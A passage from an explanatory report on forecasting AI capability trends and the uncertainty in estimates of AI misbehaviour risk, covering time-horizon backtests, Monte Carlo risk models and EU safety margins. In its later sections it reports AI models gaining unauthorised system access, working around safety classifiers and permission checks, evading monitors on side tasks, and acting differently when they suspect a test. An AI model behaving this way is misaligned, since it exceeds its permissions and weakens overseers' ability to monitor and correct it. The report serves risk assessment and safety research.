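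The two best methods first used a straight-line trend to predict a general measure of capability from release date, then used an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. For leading AI models, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points when the measure was a summary of other benchmark scores, and 9.5 points when it was a rating based on which model's answers users preferred. Predicting the score directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points.

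These figures are for the central predictions only. Pimpale and colleagues did not check the coverage of any intervals in the backtest. Some of their test windows were as short as two months, and they acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods.

Their forecasts for AI agents do have 95% intervals, calculated from 10,000 bootstrap refits. The best agents were forecast to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for agents matching human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Because that interval spans nearly eight years, a result inside it would be only weak evidence that the method works.

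Whether such a forecast comes true also depends on how hard people try to get good results from the model. The same version of Claude scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple set-up and 62% with the best public one.

### METR's seven-month doubling time

METR's trend is the best-known forecast that has been checked against later data. The original doubling time was about seven months (166 to 240 days). In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months (107 to 161 days). The two intervals do not overlap. For AI models since 2024, the estimate was 89 days.

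Part of the change came from new test tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so dropping the earlier years explains about half of the fall from seven months. The new tasks, along with a slightly different set of AI models, explain the rest. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but it cautions that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

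The original interval described the average doubling time since 2019 and did not imply that the pace would last. METR's estimate over the whole record is still 196 days. As a forecast, though, a doubling time of seven months proved too slow within a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of about an hour. A year of growth from there gives 3.4 hours at the original pace, or 4.6 hours at the fast end of the interval. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3. Its estimate stays well above the forecast even after METR's rough correction for noise in the task lengths.

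### The S-curves of February 2026

Ge and colleagues argued in early February 2026 that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading AI models, the newest from November 2025. The fit placed the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025.

An S-curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR had measured two of the best AI models from around that date, o3 and Grok 4, at 94 and 109 minutes, so the implied ceiling was a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate exceeded that ceiling in December, but its interval extended well below it. Opus 4.6, which METR added to the record on 20 February, about two weeks after the paper appeared, is stronger evidence because even the low end of its interval is above the ceiling.

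A second version multiplied one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. That plateau has not appeared either. According to Faisal, the November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues show that the exponential trend has continued and that AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

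Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Later results do not refute their point about fragility, but they do show that a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate. The simple S-curve's squared error on the existing time horizons was less than a tenth of the exponential's. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, because they had fitted the S-curve to minimise that error, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons.

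*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this episode to United Nations projections that repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates would flatten out, and to energy forecasts that made the same mistake about growth in solar installation. These failures are hand-picked, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail. The essay also proposes, as a default, expecting a trend that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that began in 2019, seven years ago, has a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance of ending within two years.

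An AI model would take about two years to reach x = 14, so this gives a rough prior for a break in the capability trend before then. The prior depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the speed-up of early 2024, less than three years ago, raises the chance of a break to over 40%.

### Forecasts that were too low and too high

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, already above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20. Seven weeks later, she guessed more than 100 hours. By then, Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

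Her January forecast, if treated as a normal distribution in doublings, implied about a 1% probability of a time horizon above 100 hours. Either that forecast was too narrow or the March revision was too large. The November figure of about 40 hours, a working week, suggests some of both. It is close to her January 80th percentile and far below her March guess, although the tasks have changed and some AI models may have longer time horizons.

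Some expectations in 2025 were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that could have led to an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about a quarter of that. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted the GPT-5 result, and a commenter replied that the best SWE-bench score was 75%, below the 85% that the AI 2027 scenario required by the end of the month. A forecaster who responded by lowering every prediction would have been further off by February 2026.

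### Which measurement settles a forecast

A forecaster also has to decide in advance which measurement will count as the outcome, because measurements get revised. When METR updated its set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR published old and new estimates for seven AI models, and six of the new estimates fell within the old 95% intervals. This is a respectable result, but the test was easy because the old intervals allowed for an entirely new set of tasks and about two-thirds of the tasks had carried over.

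Time horizon measurements for frontier models may be too uncertain to score forecasts against. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, so a forecast of 20 hours could be far too high or far too low. METR also hadn't measured Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 at that time, and a backtest that leaves out such models may not be representative.

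A forecast can even pass on one measure and fail badly on another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap of about five doublings is larger than the distance from x = 7 to x = 10.

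Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks. His benchmark figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the conversion adds error. The gap matters to a developer whose misbehaviour tests resemble office work more than benchmarks, but it does not show that METR's trend fails on the kind of task METR uses.

### Backtests for misbehaviour rates

All of these forecasts concern capability. The UK AI Security Institute's propensity study and Li and colleagues' comparison of AI models with their predecessors contain data that could be used to backtest forecasts of misbehaviour rates, but neither reports scoring intervals on later AI models.

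The comparison by Li and colleagues allows a crude check. Suppose an analyst had predicted that each new AI model would misbehave as often as its predecessor, with a 95% margin for sampling noise alone. Two of the nine changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, so the intervals would have missed two times in nine. If their true coverage were 95%, two or more misses in nine would happen only 7% of the time. This is mild evidence that an interval for the next AI model needs to allow for more than sampling noise. The check covers only one step ahead and does not test any trend.

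A developer usually still has its old AI models, so it can run the current tests on all of them. METR, by contrast, re-estimated only 14 of 33 AI models when it changed its tasks, partly because some were no longer available. The developer should choose the tests, the definition of misbehaviour, the capability axis and the statistical model before looking at the results. Otherwise it could guarantee a successful backtest by widening the discrepancy term until the old intervals fitted the results.

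Publishing an interval before testing each new AI model would rule out such tuning, but results would come slowly. If each doubling takes 3.6 months and one new AI model is tested per doubling, ten results at a distance of one doubling would take three years, and the first result at a distance of seven doublings would take about two years.

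## What a wide interval does to a risk estimate

Widening the interval for a misbehaviour rate lengthens the error bar on the full risk estimate, and can also raise the estimate itself, even when the central prediction stays the same.

### From parameters to a risk estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scenario-based method in six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into parameters, estimate the risk without AI, pick benchmarks that indicate capability, ask experts how AI would change each parameter, and combine the answers. In the paper's cyberattack example, the parameters are the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.

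For each parameter, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The analysts turn these answers into a probability distribution, usually a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. A computer then draws one value for every parameter, calculates the risk from those values and repeats the process many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. If an attack needs all of k steps, each draw gives

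P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

and if either of two independent routes is enough, it gives 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂). The spread of the results is the uncertainty in the risk estimate.

To link the parameters to capability, experts estimate each one at about five capability levels, defined by the hardest benchmark task an AI model can solve. Murray and colleagues suggest interpolating between these estimates and extrapolating beyond them to get a curve. For a misbehaviour rate, a developer could use a fitted trend instead. With the weighted average of the line and the quadratic, each draw would pick one of the two shapes according to its weight, then sample a log-odds value from that shape's predictive distribution and convert it to a rate.

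Drawing from the mixture directly is better than summarising it first. If the straight line and the flat trend are equally likely, for example, a single Beta distribution fitted to a best guess and two limits could easily put most of its probability in the gap between the mixture's two peaks.

### Wider intervals and higher averages

Suppose that the logarithm of a small rate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so that the rate itself has a log-normal distribution. Then

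mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The mean exceeds the median because an upward error on a log scale raises the rate by more than an equal downward error lowers it. With σ = 1, one standard deviation up multiplies the rate by 2.7 and one standard deviation down multiplies it by 0.37, which average about 1.5. Averaging over the whole distribution gives a mean 1.65 times the median for σ = 1 and 7.4 times the median for σ = 2. A median rate of 0.1% therefore has a mean of 0.16% with σ = 1 and about 0.7% with σ = 2.

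The cap at 100% weakens this effect for larger rates. If the median is 5% and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, the mean is about 13%, or 2.7 times the median instead of 7.4 times.

These are the results for the invented data at x = 14, with a new model family added for comparison:

| Statistical model | Median rate | Mean rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14.8% | 16% | 0.2% |
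| Weighted average of line and quadratic | 14.5% | 17% | 4% |
| Line plus a discrepancy of 1 log-odds | 20% | 31% | About 25% |
| New family, seven doublings after a first rate of 2% | 7.6% | 21% | 15% |

Averaging over the two shapes barely changes the mean, partly because the quadratic's central prediction is lower than the straight line's. But averaging makes a rate above one half about 20 times as likely. The new family has the lowest median in the table, but its slope is so uncertain that its mean is higher than the straight line's.

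Widening the interval lowers the chance of exceeding a threshold that is below the central prediction. The chance that the rate exceeds 5% is 99% under the line and 91% under the weighted average.

Murray and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one successful incident in a year. A wider interval can raise or lower this chance. If the expected number of incidents is known to be 0.01, the chance is 1%. With the same median and σ = 2, it is nearly 5%. If the median is 1, the same widening lowers the chance from 63% to 59%, because high draws cannot raise it above 100% while low draws still reduce it.

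A raised mean deserves some suspicion because it depends heavily on extreme values. With σ = 2, half of the mean comes from the highest 2.3% of draws, and eight AI models provide almost no information about that part of the distribution. Murray and colleagues have a related problem. Their three-point estimates describe the experts' uncertainty about an average, so they probably underestimate total risk when rare outcomes are extremely harmful. Murray and colleagues recommend analyzing such outcomes separately.

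The increase also depends on holding the median fixed, as regression on log-odds does. An analyst who has good reason to trust a particular mean should instead hold the mean fixed when widening the distribution, and the median would then fall.

### Errors that several steps share

Suppose the developer's central estimates are that a new AI model takes an unauthorised action in 1% of runs and that monitoring misses 1% of those actions. Multiplying the two gives one missed action in 10,000 runs, or 100 in a million. If each estimate has a log standard deviation of 1, the mean depends on how the two errors are related:

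| Relation between the errors | Log standard deviation of the product | Mean missed actions per million runs | Chance of more than 1,000 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.4 | 270 | 5% |
| Fully shared | 2 | 740 | 12.5% |

If the two errors are independent, their variances add to 1 + 1 = 2, so the mean is exp(1) = 2.7 times the median. If both errors come from the same misjudged trend, their standard deviations add instead, so the variance is 2² = 4 and the mean is exp(2) = 7.4 times the median. In general, if the errors have correlation ρ, the mean is exp(1 + ρ) times the median.

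Both parameters plausibly depend on capability. If the new AI model is more capable than the developer thought, it may misbehave more often and also hide its actions better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some evidence that more capable models hide their actions better. On LinuxArena, a test that includes completing side tasks without detection, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile strengthened its main monitor, which offset part of this gain. Greater capability can help both the AI model evade monitoring and the monitor catch it, so the sign of the shared error is not always obvious.

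Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) notes that assuming independence can exaggerate extreme combinations when two parameters trade off against each other. It also considers leaving the relation between them unspecified and reporting bounds on the result. In the monitoring example, those bounds run from 100 missed actions per million, if the errors cancel exactly, to 740. The more common worry is that wrongly assuming independence can understate both the uncertainty and the risk of extreme outcomes, as *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) warns.

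Shared errors raise the mean of a product but not the mean of a sum. If either of two rare failures would cause harm by itself, their probabilities approximately add, so shared errors widen the interval but leave the mean about the same. The effect of a shared error therefore depends on whether harm requires both failures or only one.

Murray and colleagues account for some of the dependence between steps by giving related steps a common cause, such as the attacker's skill. In each draw, they take all the parameters from a single expert, so that one person's pessimism affects every step. For simplicity, they leave out other links, including the likelihood that more attackers will try when success is easier. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one, as a tool for modeling such links.

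For an extrapolated trend, a simpler remedy is for the developer to pick the AI model's capability and the kind of trend once in each draw, then use them for every parameter that depends on them. Drawing a new capability value for each parameter would treat one error as several independent ones.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm by misaligned AI models from "very low" to "low". It kept the higher rating in its September system card and attributed it to increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

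Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases the company disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. It also describes a 4 August report by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a separate test, where it had been given internet access deliberately.

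The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concludes that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty rather than new evidence. That distinction seems too sharp, because the incidents are evidence about how Claude models behave and could reasonably move the central estimate as well as widen the range around it. Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low", so outsiders cannot separate the two effects.

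A rating in words also hides smaller changes. Anthropic says its alignment evidence is somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because the newer model had been used less inside the company, but the rating stayed at "low". A published distribution would have shown whether the interval had widened.

### Safety margins in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to allow for uncertainty but does not prescribe an interval. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The estimate can be purely qualitative, such as "moderate".

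The stronger requirement concerns the decision. When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- limits of the assessment, including tests that failed to bring out an AI model's full abilities and the past accuracy of similar assessments;
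- possible failure of the safeguards.

A backtest measures past accuracy, so a developer whose past intervals were too narrow would have a reason to use a larger margin. The Code does not give a formula for the size of the margin.

Suppose a developer requires the upper end of the 95% interval for the misbehaviour rate to fall below 10%. At x = 10, the straight line and the weighted average of line and quadratic both have central predictions near 5%, but the line passes with an upper end of 9.4%, while the average fails with 13%. How cautious a margin defined by an interval is therefore depends on the statistical model used to compute the interval.

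Developers must report their safety margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For an estimate based on a trend, one such condition would be that the trend bends upward after x = 7. The Code also asks developers to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier and to give the assumptions and uncertainties behind each estimate, which can be a range or a distribution.

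### AI models that suspect a test

All the intervals in the example describe behaviour in tests, but a risk estimate needs the rate in real use. The two can differ if AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

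How often a model suspects a test does not show how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 suspected a test about equally often in the institute's email environment but misbehaved at very different rates. The bias could still be large. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs, misbehaves a tenth as often in those runs as in the others, and never suspects a test in real use. Its measured misbehaviour rate is then 0.96 × 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.136 times its real rate, so the real rate is 7.4 times the measured one. For a small rate, this is a shift of 2.0 log-odds, more than twice the half-width of the straight-line interval at x = 14.

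The bias can also distort the trend. If suspicion rose from zero in the first of the eight AI models to 96% in the last, the same shift of 2.0 would hide almost all of a true rise as steep as the example's. The developer would see a nearly flat line and extend it. Later test results would have the same bias, so a backtest would not expose the problem.

Tests can overstate the danger too. According to Anthropic, the instructions in the incidents disclosed in July told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. An AI model that believes it is in a simulation may take actions it would avoid in ordinary work.

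The gap between tests and real use exists even at x = 3, so no method based on distance along the capability axis accounts for it. A developer could add a separate term for the gap, with a spread set by judgment, or collect data from real use. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure includes only the cases the monitor caught, and it is not directly comparable with a rate per test scenario, because one scenario can include many completions.

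### Whether an interval can be too wide to use

An interval from 0.8% to 66% may seem useless for any decision. It may also seem to justify every decision, because people who want to release the AI model can quote the lower end and those who want to delay can quote the upper end.

Agreeing on a decision rule in advance removes that freedom. If the chance of a rate above 50% must be below 1%, then at x = 14 the straight line passes and the weighted average fails. People can still disagree about how much weight the quadratic deserves, but that is a disagreement about the trend, not about which end of the interval to quote. The decision can also be clear even when the interval is wide, as Draper's analysis of the Challenger launch showed.

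The objection is stronger against the priors, because someone could choose a discrepancy term large enough to fail any AI model in order to block every release, or set it to zero in order to approve them all. It helps to fix the settings before seeing the results and to report the answer for several settings. If the decision changes between reasonable settings, the data do not support a confident decision either way, and a narrow interval from a single trend shape would hide that.

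Researchers can also use a wide interval to decide what to study next. Murray and colleagues use sensitivity analysis to find which parameter's uncertainty contributes most to the upper end of a risk estimate. If the misbehaviour rate has a log standard deviation of 2 and the monitor's miss rate has one of 0.5, with independent errors, the misbehaviour rate accounts for 94% of the variance in the log of their product. Measuring the miss rate more precisely would then hardly narrow the interval.

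The most useful further measurement is often a test of an AI model part of the way to the target. These are the results for the weighted average of line and quadratic, including a case in which a new test at x = 10 finds a rate of 4.9%, exactly on the old line:

| Target | AI models tested | 95% interval | Chance that the rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 10 | x = 0 to 7 | 1.5% to 13% | 0.1% |
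| x = 14 | x = 0 to 7 | 0.8% to 66% | 4% |
| x = 14 | x = 0 to 7, and x = 10 | 6% to 30% | 0.3% |

In log-odds, the interval at x = 14 is about 2.4 times as wide as the one at x = 10. The straight line alone gives a ratio of only 1.3, so shortening the distance helps much more when the analysis allows for curvature. One intermediate result removes most of the extra width at x = 14 because it rules out the sharper bends. A bend after x = 10 would still be possible, but the developer would be extrapolating over four doublings instead of seven.

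Later measurements do not always settle the shape of a trend. After adding Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to its capability index, Anthropic judged that the jump at Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once without making it steeper. METR's November estimate of a speed-up leaves that conclusion in doubt.

Developers can use snapshots from a single training run as intermediate AI models. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training and considers the trend across them as well as the final version, and the EU Code calls for lighter tests at set points, such as amounts of training compute. But a snapshot may not have had its final safety training, so it could misbehave at a different rate from a finished AI model of the same capability. A trend that combines snapshots with finished models would need a separate term for that difference.
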